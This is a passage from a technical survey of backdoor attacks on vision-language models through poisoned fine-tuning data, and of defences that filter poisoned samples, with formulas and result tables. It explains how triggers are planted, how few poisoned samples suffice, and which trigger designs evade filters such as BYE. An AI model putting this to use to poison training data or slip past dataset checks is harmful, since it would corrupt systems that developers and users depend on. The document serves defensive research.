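MTAttack optimises the triggers together so that each forms its own cluster. With four triggers, its ASR was at least 95.55% and its confusion rate at most 4.25% on every model and dataset tested. The improvement was large on Qwen2.5-VL but modest on LLaVA-1.5, where even the unoptimised Blended trigger had an ASR above 92% with four targets.

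The results on Qwen2.5-VL are hard to interpret. On Flickr-30K, VL-Trojan did much worse with one trigger than with two or four. On COCO, its four triggers almost never produced the right response, although the model gave a wrong one 70.08% of the time. Overlapping features alone don't readily explain this, because a model that gave the same response to all four triggers would still be right for one of them, or 25% on average. Wang and colleagues don't explain either result, and they give only one figure per condition, so an unstable training run or an error in adapting VL-Trojan could be the cause.

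Success varied with the target on this model too. Wang and colleagues used the same VL-Trojan trigger for four target responses. On Flickr-30K, the ASR was 4.00% for descriptions of a public figure, 8.70% for road signs, 53.30% for harmful behaviour and 76.20% for a website link. MTAttack's ASR was at least 93.60% for all four. Since VL-Trojan's trigger was the same each time, either some responses are harder to attach to it or the training runs varied greatly.

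VL-Trojan lost little effectiveness on new photographs in the models where it already worked. With a trigger made and planted using Flickr-30K, its ASR on COCO was 99.60% for LLaVA-1.5 and 90.20% for MiniGPT-v2. The Blended trigger's ASR fell to 45.00% on MiniGPT-v2 in this test, although redrawn pictures had hardly reduced it on OpenFlamingo. How well a trigger carries over to new images therefore also depends on the model.

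All of these tests put the different triggers in the images. An attacker who also gave each target its own text string might see much less confusion, since the near-perfect results for VL-Trojan on Qwen2.5-VL in *BackdoorVLM* came mainly from the text part of the trigger.

### More control over training, and targets chosen later

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) studies a training-level attacker, who adds a loss that keeps the rest of the answer faithful to the picture. The target is a word, a sentence or a web address inserted into an otherwise correct caption or answer. In BLIP-2, with only the connector trainable, the attack success rate was 97.5% to 99.7% across captioning and question answering. On MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, it was 95.6% to 98.6%.

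BLIP-2 can therefore be backdoored, even though MABA generalised poorly on it. A whole sentence also worked as well as a single word as the target, unlike in VL-Trojan's test with 23 poisoned samples. Lyu and colleagues tried poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, which may be high enough to make up for the longer target. Their extra loss mainly helps to hide the attack. A BadNets patch succeeded 98.0% of the time on Flickr8k, slightly more often than TrojVLM, but its captions for triggered images were worse, with a CIDEr score of 101.5 against TrojVLM's 114.3.

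An attacker can control training without having the victim's original dataset. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) consider this case in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, and call the usual assumption that attackers have the original data "often unrealistic".

In all these attacks, the attacker must choose the target response before tuning. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) removed that limit for captions. As in VL-Trojan, the attacker only contributes poisoned samples, but the model learns a general rule linking what a trigger represents to the caption it should write. The attacker can then make triggers for new captions after the victim finishes tuning, without access to the victim's weights.

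Lin and colleagues tested captions that hadn't appeared in the poisoned data, and counted a success when the model's caption was similar enough in meaning to the target. On Flickr8k, triggers with a disguised meaning succeeded 69.00% to 87.67% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, 60.67% to 84.33% on Qwen3-VL, and 64.67% to 85.67% on MiniGPT-v2. An undisguised trigger reached 92.00% on LLaVA-1.6, but a clean model's captions also counted as successes 43.33% of the time, because the model described the small picture that served as the trigger. With the disguised triggers, the clean model's rate was 2.00% or less, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of their success.

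In the same test, TrojVLM had an ASR of 97.57% and MTAttack 100.00% for targets included in the poisoned data, but both had 0% for a new target. This follows from their design, because tuning never connected the new trigger with a response. *IAG* (2025), an attack on models that locate objects in images, can generate triggers from text. Lin and colleagues adapted it to captions, and its ASR for new targets was between 37.33% and 49.67%.

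### Model families and sizes

These studies test a fair range of open models, including OpenFlamingo, Otter, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, MiniGPT-v2, two generations of LLaVA and two of Qwen's vision models. *IAG* adds InternVL-2.5-8B and Ferret-7B. Most of the models with a stated size have seven or eight billion parameters, and the largest is the nine-billion version of OpenFlamingo.

None of these studies tests a closed frontier model, though a public test may exist elsewhere. Outside researchers can't easily run such a test because they can tune the model on poisoned data only if the developer offers fine-tuning on images. Even then, they couldn't choose which parts of the model to freeze, and they couldn't inspect its features afterwards. Liang and colleagues saw a trend between three and nine billion parameters, but that range is too narrow and includes too few models to predict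 how a much larger system would respond to the same number of poisoned samples.

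## Can clustering find the poisoned samples?

Clustering can find poisoned samples if the trigger gives them something in common that clean samples lack. The hard part is choosing a measurement on which the two groups differ. The first methods were made for classifiers and compared the features of samples with the same class label. Instruction-tuning data has no class labels, so a newer method, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), measures how a multimodal language model spreads its attention over the image. BYE found most of the poisoned samples in its developers' tests, but those tests used small image patches in 10% of the training data, which are much easier to detect than VL-Trojan's 0.5%.

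### Activation clustering

A backdoored classifier can give a clean image and a poisoned one the same label for different reasons. It may recognise a speed-limit sign by its digits, but label a stop sign "speed limit" because of a trigger sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for this difference in the network's last hidden layer in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*.

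They first train the classifier on the suspect data and record the layer's activations for every training sample. They then sort the samples by label and compress each sample's activations to ten numbers. Finally, they divide the samples of each label into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every sample to the nearer one.

Results for such filters usually include precision, the share of removed samples that really are poisoned, and the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$:

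$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Activation clustering had an F1 score of 99.96% on handwritten digits with 10% poisoning. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 15.80%, so the method depends on what the network has learned about the trigger. Activation clustering also perfectly separated the poisoned reviews in a test on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature.

However, k-means produces two clusters even if there is no poison, so the defender must still decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three checks. The first compares the clusters' sizes, since clean classes tend to split roughly in half. The second uses the silhouette score, which is high if samples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. The third removes a cluster, trains a new classifier on the remaining data, and tests whether it gives the removed samples their original labels.

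The first two checks can fail to distinguish a poisoned class from a clean one. A class of warning signs with 30% poisoning split 29% to 71%, but a clean class of digits split 30% to 70%, and both had a silhouette score of 0.09. The third check requires another round of training, but it worked. The new classifier gave only 1% of the signs removed from the poisoned class their false label.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also found that silhouette scores for clean and poisoned sets overlapped, and many clean sets scored among the highest. The study tested patterns that fool normally trained networks, so nothing in training would have led the networks to separate samples with these patterns from clean ones. Still, the high scores for clean sets suggest that silhouette scores could flag clean data as poisoned.

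### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also compare samples within each label, but they rank the samples instead of dividing them into clusters. After training on the suspect data, they compute the average feature vector $\bar R$ for a label and find the direction $v$ in which that label's features vary most. Each sample $x_i$ with features $R(x_i)$ then gets the score

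$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the poisoned samples lie far from the clean ones, they stretch the features in one direction and get the highest scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring samples and trains a new model on the rest. The number to remove is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects, so the method always discards some clean data.

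Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 for each of ten labels. In one run, they added 250 poisoned images labelled as birds, and the attack succeeded 74.20% of the time. The filter missed 57 of the poisoned images, but the attack succeeded only 2.00% of the time on the retrained model, close to the 1.20% for a model trained on clean data. In many other runs, the filter found every poisoned image.

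They also proved when the ranking must work. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of poisoned samples within a label, and let $\sigma$ limit the standard deviation of both groups in every direction. The ranking separates almost all the poisoned samples from the clean ones if the distance between the groups' means is at least

$$\sigma\sqrt{6/\epsilon}$$

This comes to about 11 standard deviations when 5% of the samples are poisoned and 35 when 0.5% are. The ranking can also work with a smaller gap, but the formula illustrates why rare poisoned samples are harder to find. A few samples add little to the variance of the features, even if they lie far from the clean ones.

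An attacker can also keep the gap small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose features lie close to those of the target class. The researchers hid 100 of them among 800 images and set the defence to search the right class. It flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of these was poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models that process program code.

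### Samples that the model learns too quickly

Poisoned samples may also stand out during training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data. A single pattern that always goes with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of cats or lorries.

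Simply removing the samples with the lowest loss doesn't work well, because some poisoned samples still have a high loss and many clean ones soon reach a low one. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap during the first stage of training. For a sample with loss $\ell$, they minimise

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell$$

with $\gamma$ set to 0.5. Training proceeds normally while the loss is above 0.5, but pushes it back up whenever it falls below. Clean samples tend to stay near this value, while poisoned ones still fall below it because the model learns them so quickly.

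The defender then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. In the second stage, training lowers the loss on the remaining data and raises it on the isolated samples, so the model unlearns the connection between trigger and label. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the data was enough to remove a backdoor even when half the data was poisoned.

The method assumes that far more than 1% of the data is poisoned. In the earlier example of a company with 23,200 triplets, 1% is 232 samples, but only 116 are poisoned. Even a perfect ranking would therefore isolate 116 clean samples, and the model would unlearn their correct captions.

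The losses also have less time to separate, because Liang and colleagues tuned OpenFlamingo for only three passes, whereas Li and colleagues trained small classifiers over many. But VL-Trojan's triggers are designed to be easy to learn, which should make the loss on its poisoned samples fall especially quickly.

### Why class labels matter

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both search for poisoned samples one label at a time. In an image-captioning dataset, almost every response is different, so the samples can't be grouped by label. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes a version of activation clustering that clusters a whole dataset of programs at once, without grouping them first. A defender could use the same method on triplets, but for two reasons the clusters would be less likely to correspond to clean and poisoned samples.

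One reason is that sorting by label concentrates the poison. The 250 poisoned bird images in CIFAR-10 made up about 5% of the images labeled "bird" but only 0.5% of the whole dataset, the same rate as in VL-Trojan's main experiments. Without labels, the distance at which spectral signatures are guaranteed to succeed rises from 11 to 35 standard deviations, and the standard deviation also grows because the data is more varied.

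The other is that a captioner has to represent many more differences between images. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method works because a classifier doesn't need to distinguish images within a class. In their tests, the method still worked on a class made up of sevens, eights and nines, apparently because training had never required the network to tell those digits apart. A captioner does need to tell a beach from a kitchen and a dog from a cat. If k-means divides its training data in two, the clusters may be indoor and outdoor photographs rather than poisoned and clean ones.

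Defenders could use the responses as substitute labels. If 116 photographs have the same caption about a banana, counting repeated sentences would reveal them without any clustering. But many clean datasets also repeat short answers such as "yes" or "B" thousands of times. An attacker can also vary the wording, or add an advertisement to the end of otherwise different and correct answers, so that no two responses match.

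Chen and colleagues' third check may be easier to adapt than the clustering. The defender could remove a suspicious group, tune the model on the rest, and ask it to caption the removed photographs. If the model describes streets where the dataset's captions describe bananas, the group is probably poisoned. The defender would need a way to compare free-text answers and a method for finding suspicious groups.

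### Comparing every image with every other

VL-Trojan's strategy suggests one such method. Because its image trigger separates poisoned features from clean ones and pulls them together, Liang and colleagues propose searching for exactly this pattern, in two steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of images, and keep the images that belong to very similar pairs.
2. Compare the images that remain with the rest of the dataset, and treat those with low similarity as suspects.

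The defender then removes the suspected samples and tunes the model on the remaining data. The defender doesn't need class labels and, if the vision encoder is frozen, can compute the features before any tuning. A dataset of 23,200 images has about 269 million pairs, which is manageable because each comparison is a simple calculation.

The 2024 preprint doesn't test this proposal or give similarity thresholds. The proposal's second step is meant to spare ordinary near-duplicates, such as several photographs of the same street in a dataset full of streets, but it wouldn't spare a distinctive group of clean images. If the company's data included 500 scanned invoices, these would resemble one another and differ from the street photographs, just as poisoned images would. Removing them would leave the model with no invoices to learn from.

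Liang and colleagues' own spot-the-difference dataset would be another difficult case. It consists of pairs of similar images, so the first step could select much of the clean data, leaving little for the second step to compare the selected images with.

A person could often recognise such mistakes. Chen and colleagues made this easier by showing each cluster of images as a mosaic of thumbnails and listing the typical words in each cluster of texts. One cluster of 479 film reviews contained the trigger along with words such as "good" and "fun", although all the reviews were labelled negative. With a mosaic, a person could see that a cluster of invoices looked harmless, and would notice the same odd patch repeated across unrelated scenes.

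The proposal also depends on the attacker having used the right encoder. When VL-Trojan's triggers were made with other encoders, the poisoned features were poorly separated, but the attack worked once it included a text trigger. An image-similarity filter would probably miss those samples, and it would also struggle with plain patches if they hardly change the image features. Comparing instructions in the same way would help little, since many clean samples share the same request to describe a picture.

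### How BYE measures attention

BYE uses a signal that appears only after the model has learned the backdoor. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that a poisoned model's attention shifted towards the trigger and away from the rest of the image, which they call "attention collapse". *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect, in which the parts of the image containing the trigger draw attention away from the text.

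A language model uses attention to combine information from different tokens. In each layer, attention assigns a weight to every token the model can draw on, and tokens with larger weights have more influence. BYE uses the weights on the image tokens as the model begins its answer. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, one for each square of the image.

The method has six steps:

1. Tune the model on the suspect dataset, including any poisoned samples.
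2. Run the tuned model on every training sample and record its attention to the image in each layer, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads.
3. Compute how widely the attention is spread, using a quantity called entropy.
4. Keep only the layers in which the entropy values form two well-separated groups.
5. Average each sample's entropy over these layers, divide the samples into two groups again, and remove the group with lower entropy.
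6. Tune the model on the remaining samples.

If $a_t$ is the share of the attention that goes to image token $t$, the entropy over $T$ tokens is

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \log a_t$$

With natural logarithms, attention spread evenly over 576 tokens has an entropy of $\log 576 = 6.36$, the highest possible value. Suppose instead that one token receives 90% and the other 575 share the remaining 10% equally. Then

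$$H = -0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{575} = 0.09 + 0.87 = 0.96$$

A patch may cover several tokens. If four of them share the 90%, the entropy is about 2.2, which is still much lower than for evenly spread attention.

These examples assume that the weights on the image add up to 1. In practice, part of the model's attention goes to the text. If half went to the text and the other half were spread evenly over the image, putting the raw weights into the formula would give 3.52 instead of 6.36. The sample would look suspicious merely because some of the attention went to the text. Rong and colleagues describe the attention as normalised, which should avoid this problem, although their formulas don't include the rescaling.

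### Choosing the layers and the samples

To look for two groups in a layer, BYE fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to the entropy values. This is a pair of bell curves, each with its own mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and share of the samples. The distance between them is the bimodal separation index:

$$\text{BSI} = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

Suppose one group has a mean entropy of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other has a mean of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The index is

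$$\frac{|5.0 - 3.0|}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.6^2}} = \frac{2}{0.78} = 2.56$$

BYE keeps layers with an index of at least 2, so it would use this one. If the means were only one unit apart, the index would be 1.28 and BYE would discard the layer.

BYE then averages each sample's entropy over the chosen layers, fits another pair of curves to these averages, and assigns each sample to the more probable group. With the numbers above and 10% poisoning, a sample with an entropy of 3.6 would have a 74% chance of belonging to the low group, so BYE would remove it.

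The defender doesn't need clean reference data or a copy of the trigger. The choice of clustering algorithm matters little. Replacing the Gaussian mixture with k-means changed the F1 score by less than half a point in six of eight tests and by at most 3.33 points in the others. A fixed entropy cut-off of 4.5 did far worse, with F1 scores between 26.58% and 72.06%, because typical entropy varies between models and datasets.

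### Results at 10% poisoning

Rong and colleagues used LoRA to tune LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on four datasets: ScienceQA (school science questions), IconQA (questions about diagrams), RSVQA (questions about satellite images) and Flickr30k (captioned photographs, also used to test VL-Trojan). They put a small black square in the centre of 10% of the images and replaced the responses to those images with a fixed phrase.

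| Model and dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | ASR before BYE | ASR after BYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 98.82% | 94.69% | 96.71% | 97.32% | 0.05% |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 99.87% | 86.40% | 92.65% | 87.85% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 95.82% | 80.30% | 87.38% | 82.80% | 1.40% |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.80% | 99.40% | 99.60% | 99.90% | 0.00% |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 92.40% | 97.91% | 95.08% | 97.12% | 8.97% |
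| InternVL, IconQA | 98.91% | 91.00% | 94.79% | 92.13% | 6.87% |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 95.74% | 82.00% | 88.34% | 76.60% | 12.40% |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.11% | 99.80% | 99.45% | 99.76% | 7.18% |

In the ScienceQA test with LLaVA, these percentages correspond to removing 588 of about 621 poisoned samples and only seven clean ones. The model's accuracy on clean questions fell from 91.72% to 89.64%. Losing seven clean samples is unlikely to explain this drop, which may reflect ordinary variation between training runs or the smaller dataset. In the other seven tests, the clean score rose or fell by less than three points.

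It matters which samples are removed. Dropping a random fifth of the ScienceQA samples left LLaVA's attack success rate at 97.12%, because hundreds of poisoned samples remained.

On Flickr30k, the ASR on LLaVA fell to 1.40% even though BYE missed about 197 of 1,000 poisoned samples. This fits the results in *BackdoorVLM*, where about 200 samples with a small patch failed to plant a backdoor in LLaVA-1.5. BYE benefits from facing a trigger that needs many samples to work. With a more effective trigger, the samples it missed could have been enough for a successful attack.

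The results for InternVL are harder to explain. BYE's recall was higher than for LLaVA on every dataset, but between 6.87% and 12.40% of attacks still succeeded. On RSVQA, a recall of 99.80% left only about two poisoned samples out of 1,000, and two samples seem unlikely to make 7.18% of attacks succeed. Perhaps the second round of tuning started from the backdoored model, which might have kept some of what it had learned. Rong and colleagues write that they "re-finetuned" the model but don't specify the starting point.

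### How much depends on the threshold and the patch

The minimum separation index determines which layers BYE uses. Rong and colleagues varied it on ScienceQA:

| Minimum index | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all layers) | 63.93% | 48.13% | 95.17% |
| 0.5 | 78.95% | 67.78% | 94.52% |
| 1.0 | 93.68% | 96.90% | 90.66% |
| 1.5 | 94.16% | 97.75% | 90.82% |
| 2.0 | 96.71% | 98.82% | 94.69% |
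| 2.5 | 96.19% | 96.74% | 95.65% |
| 3.0 | no layer qualifies | – | – |

Using every layer finds just as many poisoned samples, but more than half of the samples it removes are clean. Results are stable for thresholds between 1.0 and 2.5. At 3.0, BYE can't select anything, even though the dataset contains hundreds of poisoned samples. A weaker trigger could cause the same failure at 2.0 if it separated the groups less clearly. Defenders couldn't tune the threshold this way on their own data, because calculating the F1 score requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

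The patch's appearance matters too. Rong and colleagues tested several variants on ScienceQA with LLaVA:

| Trigger | Precision | Recall | F1 | ASR after BYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square in the centre | 98.82% | 94.69% | 96.71% | 0.05% |
| Black square in a random place | 92.93% | 93.08% | 93.00% | 0.19% |
| Checkerboard patch | 80.10% | 95.81% | 87.22% | 0.04% |
| Several patches over the image | 78.81% | 88.56% | 83.40% | 1.16% |

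(For the random position, Rong and colleagues give an F1 score of 93.56%. An F1 score can't be higher than both precision and recall, so the table contains the value calculated from these.)

Spreading several patches over the image to distribute the model's attention helped poisoned samples evade BYE to some extent. BYE missed about 71 poisoned samples instead of 33, and removed about 148 clean ones instead of seven. The poisoned samples it missed were still too few for a reliable attack. An attacker could go further by using a trigger that covers the entire image.

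### Triggers that may leave attention spread out

The blended picture is such a trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, the vision encoder's attention was more diffuse for it than for a patch. BYE measures attention in the language model rather than the encoder, so the result may not carry over directly. But if the language model's attention is also more diffuse for the blended picture, poisoned samples may not have unusually low entropy. Rong and colleagues tested only patches, so they did not check this.

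Their tests don't include VL-Trojan either. OpenFlamingo condenses the image into fewer vectors before the language model uses it, so attention to one vector doesn't correspond to attention to one square. There is some evidence that VL-Trojan affects attention in other ways. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared suspect versions of LLaVA and Otter with the official clean models, using only clean images. Differences in the entropy of image attention identified backdoored models with an average F1 score of 98.5% across VL-Trojan and two other attacks. This method can reveal that a model has a backdoor, but not which training samples caused it.

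Text triggers are a more serious problem for BYE, which only examines attention to the image. When a rare word in the instruction activates the backdoor, the model's attention need not concentrate on one part of the image. It might even be spread more evenly than usual if the model does not use the image at all. BYE would then keep the poisoned samples, since it removes only those with low attention entropy.

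Measuring attention to the text as well might help, but the evidence is limited. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that average attention entropy barely differed between clean and backdoored text models. Those measurements used inputs without triggers, so they don't rule out a difference on poisoned samples. For text-only question answering, *GradSentry* (2026) instead filters samples by the entropy of their gradients, which describe how each sample would change the model's weights.

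### Rare poison and unusual clean samples

All of BYE's reported tests use a poisoning rate of 10%, twenty times the rate in VL-Trojan's main experiments. At a lower rate, a sample needs lower entropy for the Gaussian mixture to assign it to the low-entropy group. With the two curves from the earlier example, the dividing line is at an entropy of about 3.75 when 10% of the samples are poisoned, and BYE would find 89% of the poisoned samples. At 0.5%, the line drops to about 3.32, and BYE would find only about 70%.

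This calculation also assumes that the program fits both curves correctly. With 116 poisoned samples among 23,084 clean ones, both curves in the best fit may instead describe variation in the clean data. The poisoned samples would then be a tiny part of one group, or the separation index would be too low for BYE to choose any layer.

Clean data can also contain two groups. Suppose a fifth of the company's triplets involve reading a price from a label, and the rest involve describing the whole scene. Reading a price requires attention to a small area, so the entropy values could form two clear groups without any poison. BYE would then remove the price questions. Each dataset in Rong and colleagues' tests contained a single kind of task, and they report no test on an entirely clean dataset.

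BYE also requires two full rounds of tuning and an extra pass over all the samples to record the attention, which roughly doubles the compute. The first round produces a backdoored model that the defender must not deploy. The operator of a fine-tuning service could run the method because it has access to the attention weights, but a customer who only uploads data and receives answers from the tuned model could not.

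## How many poisoned samples must a filter remove before training?

A filter can miss some poisoned samples, as long as too few remain for the model to learn the backdoor. Liang and colleagues planted a working VL-Trojan backdoor with just 23 poisoned samples, which is how many remain if a filter finds 80% of 116.

### The bar set by 23 samples

Liang and colleagues tuned the smallest OpenFlamingo model on their image-description dataset at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 1%. These results come from that test and their other experiments (the exact figures are for COCO):

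| Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | ASR of VL-Trojan | ASR of BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.1% | over 80% | close to zero |
| 58 | 0.25% | 97.86% | 0.66% |
| 116 | 0.5% | 99.82% | 37.30% |

Suppose an attacker plants $n$ poisoned samples and the model can tolerate $m$ of them without learning the backdoor. The filter then needs a recall of at least

$$R = 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

The BadNets patch had almost no effect with 58 poisoned samples, so finding half of the 116 would have been enough to stop it. For VL-Trojan, fewer than 23 poisoned samples can safely remain, so the filter has to find more than 80% of the 116. Liang and colleagues did not test poisoning rates below 0.1%, so the safe number could be 20 or two.

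The required recall also rises with the number of samples planted. If an attacker plants 1,000 VL-Trojan samples, a filter that finds 97.7% of them still misses 23. A recall of 95% may therefore be enough to stop one attack but not another.

### Does the number matter, or the share?

The formula assumes that a model tolerates the same number of poisoned samples whatever the dataset's size. If the poisoned share of the dataset mattered instead, 23 samples would become harmless in a large enough dataset. The BadNets results on OpenFlamingo's two tuning datasets suggested that the number matters more than the share, but those datasets also differed in other ways.

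In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on text-only models. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

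With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but with 100 it didn't. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Larger models may learn more from each example, which could have hidden any dilution of the poisoned samples by the extra clean text those models were trained on. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack remained about equally effective.

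Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the instruction tuning of a multimodal model. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The same was true when they tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

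Neither set of experiments used images or a frozen vision encoder, and the figure of 250 doesn't apply to OpenFlamingo, where a tenth as many samples were enough. But the broader pattern may still apply, because clean samples do little to counteract a trigger they don't contain. A company therefore can't count on a larger dataset to dilute an attack.

### Comparing the image with the text

BYE can only filter a dataset after the defender has tuned the victim model on it. Other filters use existing public models to examine the data before any tuning.

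The simplest is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between a CLIP model's vectors for an image and its text:

$$s_i = \cos\big(E(I_i),\, T(y_i)\big)$$

The defender removes the pairs with the lowest scores. People who collect image-caption pairs from the web already use this method to discard captions unrelated to their images. A street photograph with a caption about a banana should also get a low score.

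VL-Trojan's image trigger does nothing to hide this mismatch, because the attacker optimises it without using the banana response.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, use a multimodal language model to look for mismatches. VDC stands for Versatile Data Cleanser, which they built for image datasets with class labels. It works in three steps:

1. A text model writes questions based on the label. For "airplane", it might ask whether the object in the image is designed for flying. VDC adds general questions, such as a request to describe the image briefly.
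2. A multimodal model answers the questions from the image.
3. VDC compares the answers with those that the label would lead one to expect, and removes the sample if fewer than half agree.

Suppose VDC uses six questions to check a street photograph labelled "banana". The multimodal model's answers describe a street with no visible fruit. If none of the answers agrees with the label, the score is zero and VDC removes the photograph. If three agree, the score is exactly 0.5 and VDC keeps the photograph.

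In tests with six kinds of image trigger and about 9% poisoning, VDC averaged 99.91% recall and a 2.75% false positive rate on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of ten dog breeds, where wrong labels are harder to recognise, the averages were 98.68% and 4.12%. Reducing the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.9% made almost no difference. VDC judges each sample separately, so unlike clustering, it doesn't need the poisoned samples to form a visible group.

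VDC can't distinguish an attack from an accidental labelling mistake, although a company may want to remove both. Zhu and colleagues also warn that it is unsuitable for attacks in which the label is correct.

### TraceGuard's search for shared patterns

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a few poisoned samples have to change the model's behaviour despite a large amount of clean data. An attacker can make each sample look normal, but the samples still have to reinforce one another during training.

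Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single linear layer. Let $h_i$ be the features that sample $i$ feeds into the layer, and $\delta_i$ the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The similarity between the weight changes that two samples call for is then

$$\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = (h_i \cdot h_j)\,(\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)$$

Two samples reinforce each other if their features are similar and they push the output in the same direction. In VL-Trojan, the clustering loss encourages similar features, and the shared banana response tends to make the samples push the output in the same direction.

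The features and gradients in this formula belong to the victim model, which TraceGuard never trains. Instead, TraceGuard uses a public CLIP model to look for indirect signs of the same pattern. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't guarantee these signs will reveal an attack, so whether they do has to be tested.

TraceGuard compares each sample with its ten nearest neighbours, found once by image and once by text. For the neighbours by image, $\mathcal{N}(i)$, it calculates

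$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \cos\big(T(y_i),\, T(y_j)\big)$$

This is high if similar images come with similar texts. Altogether there are six measurements. The right-hand column gives the result one would expect for a street photograph with the banana response:

| Measurement | What it compares | Street photograph with the banana response |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | The sample's text with the texts of similar images | Low, because other street photographs have street descriptions |
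| Text-to-image support | The sample's image with the images of similar texts | Low, because the other banana responses belong to beaches and kitchens |
| Neighbour disagreement | Where one arrives by going to an image neighbour and then a text neighbour, or the other way round | High, because one route leads to streets and the other to unrelated scenes |
| Support gap | How similar the neighbours are in one medium and in the other | High, because the texts are nearly identical but the images aren't |
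| Phrase frequency | How many samples share a phrase with this one | Raised, because 116 samples share the banana phrase |
| Erasure gain | Whether deleting a phrase makes the text more like those of similar images | Possibly high, if the text fits better without "banana" |

The first row assumes that the nearest images show other streets. If the trigger also clustered the poisoned images in the filter's encoder, the nearest images might be other poisoned ones, all with the banana response, and the support would be high. VL-Trojan's trigger targets the victim's encoder, ViT-L/14, and may not cluster the poisoned images in ViT-B/32, the smaller encoder that TraceGuard normally uses.

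### Choosing a cut-off without knowing the poisoning rate

Clean samples can also have extreme values. An image of a rare animal may have no close neighbours, and a common phrase may appear in thousands of clean captions. TraceGuard therefore combines the six measurements into five rankings and counts how many place each sample in the top tenth. A sample that is unusual in several ways gets a high count.

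It then chooses the ranking whose top samples also do well in the others, and has to decide how far down to cut. For a set of candidate shares $p$, from 1% to 70% of the data, it calculates

$$p\,\big(c(p) - 2\big)$$

where $c(p)$ is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. The candidate with the highest value wins, provided that $c(p)$ is at least 1. Suppose the difference is 3.5 for the top 5%, 3.2 for the top 10% and 2.2 for the top 20%. The values are 0.075, 0.12 and 0.04, so TraceGuard provisionally selects the top 10%.

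This formula is biased toward 10%. Each of the five rankings has a tenth of the data in its top tenth, so the average count over the whole dataset is always 0.5. The formula's value therefore can't exceed about 0.14 at 5%, 0.30 at 10%, 0.20 at 15% and 0.10 at 20%, and it is always negative from 30% upwards.

TraceGuard can replace the provisional selection in a second stage. If a phrase is common among the selected samples but rare elsewhere, TraceGuard considers removing every sample that contains it, including those below the cut. If no phrase qualifies, it looks for a small group of samples at the top of a ranking with values far more extreme than those just below them. It removes the qualifying replacement with the highest average count relative to the rest of the data. If no replacement qualifies, it removes the provisional selection.

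### Results on VL-Trojan

Li and colleagues reproduced VL-Trojan on the image-description dataset that Liang and colleagues used, at the original poisoning rate. They applied each filter, tuned a model on what remained, and compared it with a model tuned on the unfiltered data:

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Fall in ASR, in points | Change in clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 96.55% | 4.58% | 96.14 | −1.52 |
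| VDC | 86.21% | 16.17% | 95.98 | −0.51 |
| TraceGuard | 100.00% | 9.55% | 96.08 | −1.19 |

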